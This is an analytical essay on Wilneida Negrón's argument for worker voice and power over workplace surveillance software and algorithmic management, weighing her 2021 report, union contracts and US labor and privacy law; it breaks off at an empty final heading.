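# Wilneida Negrón on worker power over workplace AI and algorithmic management

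## Negrón's work and the market for worker-monitoring software

Wilneida Negrón is a political scientist and technologist at Coworker, a US nonprofit that helps workers organize to improve their conditions. She argues that workers should share in decisions about the software that monitors, scores, schedules and pays them. She considers privacy rules alone insufficient because the software also shifts power toward employers. She therefore wants worker voice (a way for workers to be heard on a decision) and worker power (their ability, usually acting together, to change or block it).

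The publisher's biography for Negrón's 2026 book, *The Human Interface*, says she started out as a social worker and therapist for teenagers and families in the court system. She taught herself to code because the tools those people needed did not exist. In 2015 she became a fellow at Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. There, according to Data & Society's *Wilneida Negrón*, she brought civil and criminal justice groups together to look at how "big data" might discriminate. She then worked at the Ford Foundation, where she tried to help labor movements find and use economic partnerships, according to Coworker's staff page, *Who We Are*. She has a doctorate in comparative politics and specialized in the effects of new technologies in East Asia and Latin America.

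She also works with people in the industry she criticizes. She co-founded the Startups & Society Initiative, which brings founders, executives and investors together with labor advocates. She advises the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that large technology companies founded), the ethics council of Axon (a maker of Tasers and police body cameras) and Responsible Innovation Labs. She is not against startups in general, and her author page at the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* lists an article that calls for early investment in technology companies that put the public interest first.

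Sources differ on Negrón's current job title. The Associated Press called her Coworker's director of research and policy in an August wire story, ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026). Her publisher and Interledger's *Wilneida Negrón* list her as "director of worker innovation and impact". The second title is probably newer, since she was already using the first in June 2023, when she signed Coworker's *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information* (2023).

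### Algorithmic management, bossware and Little Tech

Algorithmic management is the use of software and worker data to do a manager's tasks, such as scheduling, setting pace and pay, rating and disciplining. Negrón and Aiha Nguyen, a researcher at Data & Society, give an example in SSIR's *The Long Shadow of Workplace Surveillance*. An Amazon warehouse worker they call Rina has to inspect 1,800 items an hour, and scanners on the conveyor belt measure her pace. Any unscheduled break, including a trip to the bathroom, counts as "time off task", which can get her disciplined or fired. Idle time when the belt slows down also counts, unless she asks for other work.

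Bossware is the software and devices that employers use to monitor workers or to automate decisions about them. Office workers are most likely to encounter it as a program on a company laptop, such as ActivTrak, which is listed in Coworker's *Bossware and Employment Tech Database* (2021). ActivTrak tracks mouse and keyboard use, can view the screen, and shows the employer how people spend their working time.

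The two terms overlap. Rina's scanners are bossware and also do part of a supervisor's job, whereas a program that only stores screenshots for a human manager to review is bossware but doesn't manage anyone. Usage also varies. In *More Than Monitoring*, the media scholar Munn (2024) gives the usual definition as software on an employee's computer that tracks clicks, keystrokes and app use, but he finds it too narrow because much of this software now runs in the cloud and many of the people it tracks are contractors or temps. Recent usage also includes hardware. In *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, Lansing (2026) describes a California report from October that counts GPS trackers, cameras, microphones and wearables.

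Little Tech is Negrón's own name for the businesses that sell all this. Negrón (2021), in *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers*, defines it as an "unregulated marketplace" of products that collect data about workers at almost every step, from hiring and productivity to benefits and retraining. The sellers she has in mind are

- long-established commercial vendors such as Oracle and Thomson Reuters;
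- business intelligence firms, for example Perceptyx, which surveys employees on behalf of their employers;
- military and defense suppliers, some of which sold thermal cameras to workplaces during the pandemic;
- startups, app developers and brokers of employment data.

Negrón's "little tech" category includes Oracle, and she concedes in a footnote that some of the companies are "by no means small". She sorts by product, so a large company can be included for a niche tool. The companies in the group all get less attention from the public and lawmakers than Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft do. Bills written with those five in mind often apply only to companies above a certain revenue or number of people's records, and many of the vendors in her database fall below those thresholds.

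Technology investors also use the phrase "Little Tech", but as praise. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses it for startups that it thinks government should protect from heavy regulation and from large, entrenched companies. Negrón's report, which came out before the firm adopted the slogan, names Andreessen Horowitz among the funds that had backed problematic products with little checking.

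### The 2021 report

The report grew out of Coworker's conversations with frontline workers during the pandemic. Coworker runs a website for workplace petitions, and over about a year more than 300,000 frontline workers took part in more than 300 pandemic-related campaigns there. The staff kept hearing from them about new technology, such as temperature scanners at the door, apps that advance part of a paycheck, and facial recognition for people claiming unemployment benefits, so they started a list of these technologies. Ayden Férdeline researched and built the database, and Negrón wrote the report.

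Negrón's team catalogued more than 550 products from November 2020 to May 2021. Each product is counted separately, so a firm with three tools can appear three times. Negrón took investor information from Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups, and app permissions from the Google Play store. For information on privacy, she relied on vendors' privacy statements, terms of service and any public impact assessments. She does not claim the list is exhaustive. The team stopped once it felt it had enough evidence that such products were everywhere, and it left out or missed hundreds more.

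Negrón's report deliberately left out the large gig platforms, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart. Negrón explains that she was counting products and wanted recent ones. But the report's categories still include gig platforms, and it has a long case study of GoPuff, a delivery company that had raised $3.4 billion by June 2021.

Negrón dates the products inconsistently. When describing her method, she places 31% of them in 2020–2021 and the rest between 2018 and 2020, but in her conclusion she writes that more than 550 appeared "during the pandemic". The first account is more reliable, and it dates most of the catalogue to before 2020–2021. Some products are probably older than 2018, since the database includes a staff-management system from the payroll company ADP, and Negrón later described ActivTrak as a vendor that had "been around for a while".

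She sorted the products into four groups: performance and productivity monitoring; workplace safety; benefits, health and well-being; and "optimization" of the labor market, which covers hiring tools, gig platforms, retraining and automation. Safety products made up 40% of the total, which fits a year of fever checks and contact tracing, and optimization products made up 38%. If each product is counted once, the other two groups together account for 22%, so the productivity trackers that people associate with the word "bossware" are a minority of the database.

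By Negrón's count, about 74% of the products are platforms with several applications, usually sold by subscription, so an employer that buys one tends to stay and add features. She also found that only 35% of the products came with any information about privacy policy and data sharing.

Negrón groups the harms under six headings:

- Employers may discriminate, on purpose or not. Most of the products lacked safeguards against it, she found, and one system for retailers, Appriss Retail's Secure Store, brings criminal justice data into the management of stores.
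- Employers get more work and more data out of people without paying them better, sometimes at a cost to their safety and mental health.
- Surveillance gets easier. That erodes privacy, and it can discourage concerted activity, meaning action by workers together over their conditions, which US law protects for most private-sector employees even without a union.
- Opaque pay formulas and close tracking open up new ways to underpay people, including wage theft and collusion between employers that share pay data.
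- Low-wage workers' data becomes a commodity, and companies may use it to automate the jobs of the people who supplied it.
- Work follows people home, above all when the employer's app sits on their own phone. Amazon's Mentor app, according to press reports that Negrón cites, went on tracking delivery drivers' location after they had clocked out.

She used a longer checklist behind these headings to think through each product. It includes the sale of data to third parties, physical hazards, misclassification (treating someone as an independent contractor when they should legally count as an employee), and human trafficking. The checklist covers the *potential* for each harm, but the summary at the front of the report moves between harms that products could cause and harms that the market is already causing.

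The firmest figure on harm comes from outside the catalogue. Coworker and workers at Shipt, a grocery delivery service owned by Target, had studied pay at the company and found that a new pay algorithm reduced the earnings of 40% of the workers. One of the report's footnotes misstates this as a cut in wages "by 40%", which is a much larger claim.

### What the catalogue can and cannot show

The database is good evidence of what was on sale in 2021 and of what sellers promised employers. InterGuard, for instance, advertised that a company could install its software "silently and remotely" on a worker's machine. A survey of workers could not have revealed this, since those affected would not know. The gaps in the database are also informative, because a worker who looked for the missing information would presumably have found no more than Coworker's researcher did. In the columns for how long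 a vendor keeps data, whether workers consent and whether they can correct a mistake, many entries are "Unknown" or "Insufficient information is available to make an assessment". Nearly all of these entries are "Unknown" for Agot, which sells cameras that watch restaurant kitchens.

The database gives little evidence of how widely companies use these products. It lists clients, but the names come largely from marketing material, and a name doesn't show how many of a client's employees the product covers or which features are switched on. In the case study, Negrón writes that Argyle, a broker of employment records, "claims" to hold the records of 80% of US gig workers, a figure from the company's own memo to investors. The executive summary omits the word "claims" and presents the figure as fact.

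Employer surveys give a better, though still rough, estimate of how many companies monitor workers. Munn cites a survey of 239 US corporations in which the share using monitoring tools rose from 30% before the pandemic to 60%, and another of 1,250 businesses that also put the share at 60%. He warns that such surveys may not define "monitoring" clearly and that vendors may inflate their customer numbers.

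The database is even less able to show how the products affect workers. Its judgments about harm are based on reading documents, which can be badly misleading, as ActivTrak's entry shows. The entry describes the product as collecting "very little personal information" and as unlikely to lead to discrimination. Two years later, in the *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information*, Negrón called the same vendor "highly-intrusive". ActivTrak had added more sophisticated tools by then, but it was tracking keystrokes well before 2021, so the new tools cannot fully explain the difference.

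The same goes for entries that read "Data is not shared with third parties". Testing software takes more work than reading the vendor's privacy policy, but of the two, only testing can show that the vendor's claim is false. A project at Northeastern University tested nine monitoring platforms and found that they sent information about workers' online activity to 145 outside domains, including ones belonging to Facebook and the Russian company Yandex.

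Munn makes a different objection, that the database combines things with no common origin, purpose or technique, including in-house tools, patents, background checks and ordinary videoconferencing apps. He is right about the mixture. The total counts an optional Covid app from New Mexico State University, which deleted its data after 14 days, the same as FlexiSpy, which can record a worker's calls and download their photos without their knowledge. Munn worries that such broad criticism lets a company dismiss all objections as myths unrelated to its own product. The mixture does little to weaken Negrón's claim that a large and poorly documented market exists, but "more than 550 products" should never be read as 550 cases of spying.

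Negrón wanted workers to report how employers use monitoring software, including "off-label" uses that vendors don't advertise, so that regulators would not have to rely on its stated purpose. Coworker put a survey online to collect these reports, *Your Experience with Bossware and Employment Tech*, which people can answer anonymously. The survey can reveal abuses but not how common they are, because participation is voluntary and people with a grievance are the most likely to respond.

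### Where Negrón sets out her views

Some of these works are Negrón's alone and some are joint or institutional.

- *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers* (November 2021) is the report that Negrón wrote and Coworker published alongside the database.
- *The Long Shadow of Workplace Surveillance*, the essay with Nguyen, belongs to a series that the Ford Foundation, Negrón's former employer, sponsored. The series shares its title with SSIR's 2023 conference, where Negrón sat on the panel *Bossware Is Coming for You*.
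- The comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (June 2023) is Coworker's official answer to a request for information, over Negrón's signature.
- Negrón (2025), in *Little Tech Goes Global*, extends the argument to Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. Coworker issued it in June 2025, with eight other named contributors.
- *The Human Interface* (2026) is her book for workers themselves, including those without a union.
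- The Associated Press interview (August 2026) has her most recent statements to the press.

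## Why Negrón asks for power and not only privacy

Negrón usually writes "worker voice and worker power" as a single phrase, but workers can have a voice without having any power. The Center for American Progress report *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs* describes examples of both in the contract that Hollywood writers won in 2023. If the writers' union asks, each studio has to meet it at least twice a year to discuss how the studio uses generative AI. These meetings give writers a voice, but the studio can listen and then carry on as before. The contract also gives writers the power to refuse to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce scripts, because it forbids studios to make them do so.

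Privacy rules may give workers neither. An employer could tell its warehouse staff exactly what the scanners record, keep the data secure, and still demand 1,800 items an hour. Negrón therefore wants researchers to look beyond privacy, at how technology adds to the imbalance between workers and employers. Her argument, which runs through the 2021 report and a shorter essay, *The Next Tech Boom* (2022), comes down to five claims:

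1. Employers have more bargaining power than workers, and this is one of the main barriers to workers pushing back.
2. Monitoring tools widen the gap.
3. Some of these tools also make it harder for workers to organize.
4. Low-wage workers are the furthest from the people who design, fund and roll out the products.
5. Workers know how employers really use a tool, including for purposes its vendor never mentions.

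Few people would dispute that most employers have more power than their workers. Negrón adds that many workers sign contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, rule out class actions or forbid them to talk. She also notes that about three-quarters of private-sector workers have the right to bargain collectively. Yet nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

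It is harder to measure whether monitoring widens the gap. Negrón reasons that employers learn far more about each worker and can then discipline or fire people over risk scores that the workers cannot check. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, gave an example in the Associated Press's August 2026 story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran. She said her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned in evaluations why she took so long. She had to explain that she often needed interpreters for patients who spoke little English. Her case illustrates the mechanism, but Negrón has no before-and-after measure of bargaining power at workplaces that adopted these tools.

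### Tools that make organizing harder

Workers have to talk to each other before they can organize. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Negrón and Nguyen point out that employers can now watch many of the places where workers talk, such as social media, online forums and private email lists.

The 2021 report names 13 products that could undermine organizing. The most direct example is Perceptyx, which uses a "union vulnerability index" to compare employees' survey answers with 12 million from other clients and predict whether they will try to unionize. Negrón says 30% of Fortune 100 companies used Perceptyx, but she doesn't say how many used the index.

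Her descriptions link only three of the other products to unions. New Choice NY was a web app that encouraged public employees in New York to cancel their union membership. Facebook, according to press reports, pitched employers a workplace chat tool that could suppress words like "unionize". Amazon asked for experience with CLEAR, a records-search tool from Thomson Reuters, when it advertised for an analyst to follow "organized labor". The remaining nine include a system for spotting suspicious cashiers and a GPS tracker. An employer could use them against organizers, but Negrón's entries for them don't describe any employer doing so.

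A story from Marvin Kaplan supports Negrón. Kaplan used to chair the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces labor law for most private employers, and now works at Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents management. On the firm's podcast, *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), he recalled a meeting where someone announced an AI model that could track interest in a union from employees' emails. He is not a union partisan, so his story is fairly good evidence that such tools exist.

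The best evidence that employers have used technology against unions comes from Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*. They studied union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University through 142 documents, including news reports, labor board filings, organizers' accounts, academic work and leaked Amazon memos. They drafted a list of tactics from their notes and their own experience of organizing, then went back through the documents to code examples. They dropped one tactic, stalling, because it showed up clearly only at Amazon. Four remained:

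- **Surveillance.** Amazon ranked Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionizing, on a "heatmap" that combined staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations, among other data. Starbucks' media relations staff tracked likes, shares and comments on posts about the union.
- **Spacing** means keeping workers from communicating. Amazon used its surveillance systems to move suspected organizers apart, according to one of the reports in the collection. Boston University refused to give the union employees' contact details.
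- **Screaming** is the authors' word for drowning workers in anti-union messages. Amazon sent them as notifications through an app that its staff need for work, sometimes in the middle of the night.
- **Scabbing** covers any use of technology to replace union labor. During a strike in the 2024 holiday season, Amazon said it could shift orders to other sites, and it reportedly hired replacement drivers through its gig app, Flex.

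Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which they already knew technology had played a large part, so their study can't show how common the tactics are. They deliberately left out employers' side, and Reiber had helped organize the Boston University campaign. Some of their evidence is also thin. They are "confident" that the university used its course software to help replace striking instructors, but concede that the details are unclear. Amazon has said that it does not use cameras in its warehouses to monitor employees.

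The tactics did not always work. Workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, rejected a union by 1,798 votes to 738 in their first election, but workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for one. The Starbucks union, which relied heavily on social media, had spread to about 550 stores. The study is good evidence that employers used these tools against unions, but we can't tell from it how many votes the tools changed.

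The Whole Foods heatmap is perhaps the best reason to want more than privacy. It scored stores, and Amazon could have built much of it without reading any worker's messages, so a rule that protects each person's data might not have stopped it.

### Who decides and who knows

Negrón told the Associated Press that the workers with the least power "tend to be testing grounds" for more intrusive data collection. This seems plausible in home care. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) reports that Cornell researchers found many home care workers don't know their workplaces use AI, even though algorithms shape their hours and pay. But pharmacists and college teachers also complain of being shut out, and Negrón doesn't compare how often employers consult workers at different pay levels.

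Her claim that workers know how employers really use a tool has better support. Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing, told the Associated Press that she had discovered an administrator reading her students' essays, and her comments on them, in the software students used to submit their work. A vendor's brochure would not have revealed that the college was using the software to check on her.

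Workers can describe well what a tool does on the job, but they know much less about where the data goes. Negrón and Nguyen write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that many workers don't know how far the monitoring goes or what happens to the information. To find out, workers need answers from the employer, and a union has a legal right to ask.

### How bargaining over technology works

A US employer whose workers have a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and other working conditions. As Kaplan explained on the Jackson Lewis podcast, the duty depends on whether a tool affects working conditions, not on whether it uses AI. A delivery company that wants to time its drivers' stops has to bargain over the tracking and over whether a long stop can lead to discipline. The NLRB ruled in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras. The employer also has to give the union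 the information it needs to bargain, which could include what a tool records and how managers use its scores.

Both sides must negotiate in good faith, but neither has to agree, so workers have no veto. After a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect. The duty to bargain therefore guarantees workers a voice, and they get power when they can strike or when they win a binding term in the contract.

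A union can also give up these rights in a contract. Many contracts have a management-rights clause, which lists the decisions an employer can make alone, and unions and employers often disagree about how much it covers. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024) describes a case in which Endurance, a trash-hauling company, put video cameras in 400 trucks without bargaining. The company relied on a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment".

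A labor board judge sided with the company under a 2019 test that depended only on whether the contract's wording covered the change. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the judge found the union had given up its right to bargain over both the cameras and their effects on drivers. In December 2024 the Board reversed that decision and returned to an older rule, explained in the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*. Under that rule, a union loses its right to bargain only if it has clearly given it up, and the company's general power to change equipment didn't show that. A union can also give up its right to information if the contract is equally clear.

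The rule may not last. The Board has changed it twice since 2019, and Kaplan notes that it conflicts with the approach of the federal appeals court in Washington. He still warns employers not to rely on a broad clause. Most contracts he has seen don't mention AI.

### What unions have won

Negrón points to several unions as models. Their contracts mostly support her, though some of the terms differ from her short descriptions.

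- **Teamsters.** Negrón and Nguyen credit the union with fighting automated firings based solely on monitoring data. Its 2023 contract with UPS says the company can't discipline drivers on GPS or similar data alone, and needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence. There is an exception for dishonesty. The contract also bans recording inside the cab and sets up a joint committee to review new technology. The Center for American Progress attributes these terms to a nationwide strike, but the two sides settled before a strike began.
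- **UNITE HERE**, which represents hotel workers. Negrón says it won data and privacy protections. The term that Fortune singled out in its contract with Marriott is a different one: management must give 165 days' notice of new technology so that workers can raise concerns. The workers had gone on strike, partly over an app for housekeepers. Notice is only a form of voice, but five months gives a union time to build pressure.
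- **Professional sports.** Negrón says players' unions have bargained over wearable devices. The National Basketball Association's 2017 agreement makes wearables voluntary and bars teams from using the data in contract negotiations. Star athletes are very hard to replace, so this is a poor guide to what warehouse workers could win.

More recent contracts deal with generative AI. Video game performers ended a strike of nearly a year in 2025 with an agreement that requires their informed consent for digital replicas. They can suspend that consent during a strike, so a studio can't use their own replicas to replace them. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios in July 2026 that it had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Its members at Politico had already forced management into arbitration over AI in the newsroom.

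Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed more than 500 union agreements and found that long-standing provisions still apply to new technology, according to the Shift Project's *September 2025 Shift Monthly Meeting* (2025). Call center workers, for example, have had limits on call monitoring for about 30 years.

Most union members don't report having such protections. The political scientist Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed members across the country for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on these tools, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published the study. The most common kind of provision only requires the employer to tell workers about the tools.

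Members who reported more provisions also felt they had more say. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's appendix, each extra provision, up to six, was associated with a score 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale of "meaningful input", with demographics, sector and union held constant. This doesn't prove that the provisions gave members a say, because those who already take part in decisions are probably more likely to know what is in their contract.

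If about one US worker in ten has a union, and 38% of those workers have any contract terms on monitoring or automated management, such terms cover roughly 4% of the workforce.

### Routes for workers without a union

Negrón's other suggestions are for everyone else. The simplest is a petition, which usually counts as protected concerted activity. Workers at the insurer Cigna, for instance, used Coworker's site to campaign against production demands that had risen with new monitoring technology. A petition can embarrass an employer, but the employer has no duty to bargain with the people who sign it.

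Lack of money is another obstacle for people who organize at work. Coworker launched its Solidarity Fund in 2021 to support workers in the tech industry who take action on their working conditions. By the time of Negrón's report that year, the fund had paid stipends to 44 of them.

She also wants low-wage and white-collar workers to form alliances. She and Nguyen argue that this is now more feasible because monitoring has spread to offices. The tech industry has had walkouts and new unions, including at Google, and some of the organizers have tried to build ties with blue-collar colleagues. But workers monitored by the same employer can still have different interests, since some office staff build or run the monitoring systems. Negrón names many groups that could join such an alliance, but she gives no case in which an alliance has changed how an employer uses a tool.

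Her book *The Human Interface* came out in May 2026. Its publisher says the book explains how AI, tracking apps and scheduling tools affect pay, time and privacy. The publisher also promises questions to ask when a new system changes a job, stories of workers who pushed back, and "simple ways to speak up and protect yourself" without a union. Most of this would give a worker more voice, but it's less clear how a reader would turn that voice into power.

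Speaking up can be risky. Duong, the pharmacist, began volunteering with other pharmacists to organize a union and hoped her colleagues would voice their concerns too, but "that didn't really pan out". She says her employer ended her employment after she took medical leave, though her account doesn't establish why. Negrón said in the same Associated Press story that "workers are going to have to come together".

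### Objections

Employers have legitimate reasons to monitor people. Endurance's truck cameras were for safety, and stores want to catch theft. David Walton, a lawyer who represents employers, told a House committee in February that AI had become "mission-critical infrastructure". His testimony, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (2026), also describes the governance frameworks that employers use to manage AI's risks.

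Kaplan argues that software could make discipline more consistent, which would be fairer to workers too. One of Negrón's own examples supports his argument. GoPuff drivers complained on Reddit that managers could see the tips on each order and gave the orders with the best tips to their favorites. An automatic rule might well have treated those drivers better.

These are good arguments for using some of the tools, but they don't show that employers should decide alone. The UPS contract already covers fraud through its exception for dishonesty. Kaplan himself advises employers to involve the union in choosing and testing AI, because workers resist changes that managers force on them. The real drawback of bargaining is delay. An employer can't start using a tool that affects working conditions until it has bargained, and 165 days is a long time to wait for software that may change every month.

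A more serious problem is that unions are weak where AI is advancing fastest. Legal services, finance and office administration are among the sectors most exposed to AI and also among the least unionized, a pattern that Brookings Institution researchers call the "Great Mismatch", according to the Roosevelt Institute. This is consistent with Negrón's claim that workers lack power, but it means collective bargaining can't protect most of them soon. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that Congress could turn union-negotiated rules into federal policy if it found the political will.

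Employers could also consult workers and then ignore them. Negrón, though a critic, told the Associated Press that many employers who use surveillance tools do so openly and have employee boards review how they use them. The story gives no figures. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,588 people in which most said employers fail to explain clearly when or how they use AI tools. Both could be true, since "many" employers may still be a minority.

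Openness doesn't give a board any power either. US law forbids employers from controlling a body that deals with them on employees' behalf over working conditions. A board set up by management is therefore legally safer collecting opinions than making deals. Workers who want to know how much their board matters could ask whether it has ever stopped a tool or changed how managers use one.

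## The gaps Negrón sees in US labor and privacy law

Federal labor law gives the workers it covers a right to bargain over monitoring software, but Negrón argues that it excludes many of the workers employers monitor most closely. She finds further gaps in privacy law, in bills aimed at the largest technology companies, and in the powers of labor agencies. Most of these gaps are real, though she overstates some and gets one important number wrong.

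### Farm, domestic and gig workers

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Negrón and Nguyen start with the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gave most private-sector employees the right to unionize but excluded farm and domestic workers, who were overwhelmingly people of color. Negrón and Nguyen argue that the same groups now do much of gig work, where companies misclassify them, which again excludes them from the law's protection.

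Both exclusions are still in force. The one for domestic workers covers only people who work for a household in its own home, so a home health aide employed by an agency can unionize. Some states have given farmworkers bargaining rights, including California in 1975 and New York in 2019.

Gig workers also fall outside the Act, in their case because Congress excluded independent contractors in 1947. Whether someone is a contractor depends on the facts of the job, such as who controls the work and who supplies the equipment, so a company can't take away a driver's rights just by writing "contractor" in the agreement. A driver misclassified as a contractor already has the right to organize but may have to win a case to use it.

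Negrón and Nguyen treat the misclassification of gig workers as settled, but it is still disputed. Drivers choose their hours and can work for rival apps, which counts in the companies' favor, but the app sets the fare and can cut a driver off. The NLRB's general counsel concluded in 2019 that Uber drivers were contractors. California voters sided with the companies in 2020 by passing Proposition 22, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. In May 2025, the Department of Labor's investigators stopped applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to treat workers as contractors under federal wage law.

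States can avoid the argument by giving contractors their own bargaining rights. Massachusetts voters did this for ride-hail drivers in 2024, and a similar California law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy nonprofit. Neither law covers people who deliver food.

The number of people affected is also smaller than Negrón suggests. In her 2021 report, she writes that 1 in 3 US workers rely on gig work "to sustain their livelihood", a figure she takes from the news site Vox. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 11.9 million people, or 7.4% of workers, were independent contractors in their main job in July 2023. Adding temps, on-call workers and staff of contract firms brings the share to about a tenth. When the Bureau last counted people who got work through an app or website, in May 2017, it found 1.6 million, or 1% of workers.

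Surveys that put the share near a third of the workforce use a much looser definition. The freelance marketplace Upwork got 36% in 2021 by counting anyone who had freelanced in the previous year, so an accountant with one side project counted as much as a full-time driver. The official counts are probably low, because the contractor figure excludes second jobs and the app figure is old. But they are a better guide to how many people *rely* on this work, and they suggest millions of workers, far fewer than a third of the workforce.

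### Privacy rules written for consumers

Negrón's report found that most companies in the database gave low-wage workers different privacy protections depending on where they lived. The companies were largely following the law. The United States has no general privacy statute, and the main federal law on intercepting messages, from 1986, lets employers monitor their own systems if workers consent or the business has a reason to. About 20 states have passed broad consumer privacy laws, but almost all of them exempt data that people generate as employees. California's law has covered employees since 2023.

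Illinois has the best-known exception to the consumer focus. Since 2008, companies there have needed written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue them for violations. A Chicago cashier who clocks in with a fingerprint can sue an employer that breaks this law, but Indiana gives cashiers no comparable right.

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell workers about some kinds of electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since 2022, requires written notice at hiring and a signed acknowledgment. It applies to phone calls, email and internet use, so it probably doesn't cover the conveyor-belt scanners that measure Rina's pace at Amazon. It also sets no limit on monitoring once the employer has given notice.

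Negrón wants a federal law that includes some core principles of the European Union's privacy regulation, namely consent, limits on what companies use data for, and access to one's own data. Consent is the weakest of these at work, where even European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their boss.

### Size thresholds and the case of Argyle

Negrón also warns against a "wait to get big" approach, in which lawmakers regulate technology companies only once they are large. Her main example is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that would have made companies assess their automated systems for bias and other risks. She writes that it targeted companies with more than $50 million in revenue or data on more than 100 million people. She thought the bill might miss Argyle, the broker of employment records, because its estimated annual revenue was under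 $30 million.

The bill's text doesn't support this. Negrón has the revenue figure right, but the data threshold was one million people, and Argyle claimed to hold records on more than 40 million. The bill also covered data brokers of any size, which it defined as businesses that collect information about people who aren't their customers or employees to sell it or give others access to it. Argyle might have argued that the workers were its customers, and so that it was not a data broker, but it would still have been well over the one-million threshold.

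So Argyle is a poor example, but Negrón's general point holds. A startup that sells scheduling software to a few hundred restaurants could easily have stayed under both limits. The bill's sponsors seem to have noticed the problem, because their 2022 version lowered the revenue threshold to $5 million for companies that build decision systems for larger companies. Congress passed neither version. California's privacy law, which is in force, also has thresholds and generally applies to businesses with revenue above about $27 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households.

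Negrón argues that early rules would work because small technology companies respond quickly to new regulation, whereas Facebook and Google could sidestep Europe's rules. She cites no source for the claim about small companies. Lawmakers usually exempt them because compliance costs weigh more on a firm with ten employees than on Google. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by regulating the employer that uses the product, whatever the vendor's size.

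### Which agencies can investigate

According to Negrón's report, the Department of Labor, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the NLRB can't start an investigation without a formal complaint. Of the three, this is true only of the NLRB.

- **The NLRB** can act only after someone files a charge. It also had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025.
- **OSHA**, which is part of the Department of Labor, can inspect a workplace without a complaint, and it runs programs that target dangerous industries.
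- **The Wage and Hour Division**, also in the Department of Labor, can open its own investigations into unpaid wages and often does so in low-wage industries.
- **The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission** usually waits for a worker's charge, but one of its commissioners can file one instead.
- **The Federal Trade Commission** can open an investigation itself, including into a small vendor that misleads people about what it does with their data. It has no general authority over working conditions.

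In practice, enforcement depends more on complaints than these powers suggest. Federal and state safety agencies together have fewer than 2,000 inspectors for more than 130 million workers, so most workplaces will never be inspected unless somebody reports a problem. Inspectors who do visit can see a blocked fire exit but not how an app calculates pay. Negrón points out that no significant public source of data shows how gig platforms operate. She cites a New York Taxi Workers Alliance petition that accused Uber of refusing for years to share driver records with the state's unemployment agency. Drivers had to fax in their own records.

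Negrón misdescribes the law, but her remedy of more money for the agencies and more reports from workers still makes sense. A safety inspector can start an inspection without a worker's permission, but may well need the worker to explain what the software does.

### Market design

Negrón doesn't think privacy law would be enough even if these gaps were closed. She wants policy to include "market design", which in economics means writing the rules of a particular market, such as an auction for radio spectrum. She uses the term more loosely to mean rules on investment, disclosure and market power.

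Negrón first argues that investors reward companies that grow quickly, so vendors have little reason to slow down and check whether a product harms workers. She cites an Amnesty International study in which only one of the world's 50 largest venture capital firms had any process for checking human rights risks. A privacy law regulates what a vendor does with data but doesn't change the incentive to grow quickly.

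She would change the incentives in several ways:

- Companies and investors would have to disclose more about how they treat workers. She proposes adding "employee" to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports that some investors already use.
- Governments would review the tax breaks they give to companies. GoPuff, for example, got a New Jersey tax credit worth $39.1 million over ten years for building a distribution center.
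- Regulators would look harder at mergers. Many vendors in the database reserve the right to treat workers' data as an asset if they are sold, so a worker may agree to share it with one company and find that another owns it.

She also mentions antitrust reform, rules on who sits on company boards, and disclosure of corporate political spending.

Negrón explains convincingly why weak products reach the market, but her proposals lack detail. She points to energy and 5G as markets to learn from without explaining which of their rules would carry over. US disclosure rules apply mainly to publicly traded companies, and many vendors are private startups, so new rules would have to bind the funds that own them. The most concrete measure she cites is a 2021 Labor Department proposal to let retirement plans consider ESG factors when investing. The department adopted a version of it in 2022 and announced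 in 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The rule didn't require anyone to find out how a vendor's software affects workers.

*Little Tech Goes Global*, the 2025 report by Negrón and others on six countries, adds some evidence that privacy laws can fail. According to Coworker's summary, Brazil, Mexico and India have privacy laws but enforce them weakly, and many vendors post copied privacy notices while keeping workers' data indefinitely. Some companies in Mexico and Colombia visit workers' homes and collect data on their families. In one case, sanitation workers had to wear "wellness" devices and faced fines for resting.

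The summary describes the legal frameworks in the six countries as "outdated, poorly enforced, or nonexistent". All six had a privacy statute by 2025, so "nonexistent" can't refer to those. India's, passed in 2023, had not taken effect when the report came out, so vendors there weren't yet breaking it. Mexico had just abolished its independent privacy regulator. These cases show that a privacy statute does little without a working regulator, but that is as much a reason to fund regulators as to try market design, and it doesn't show which would work better.

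### Federal guidance withdrawn in 2025

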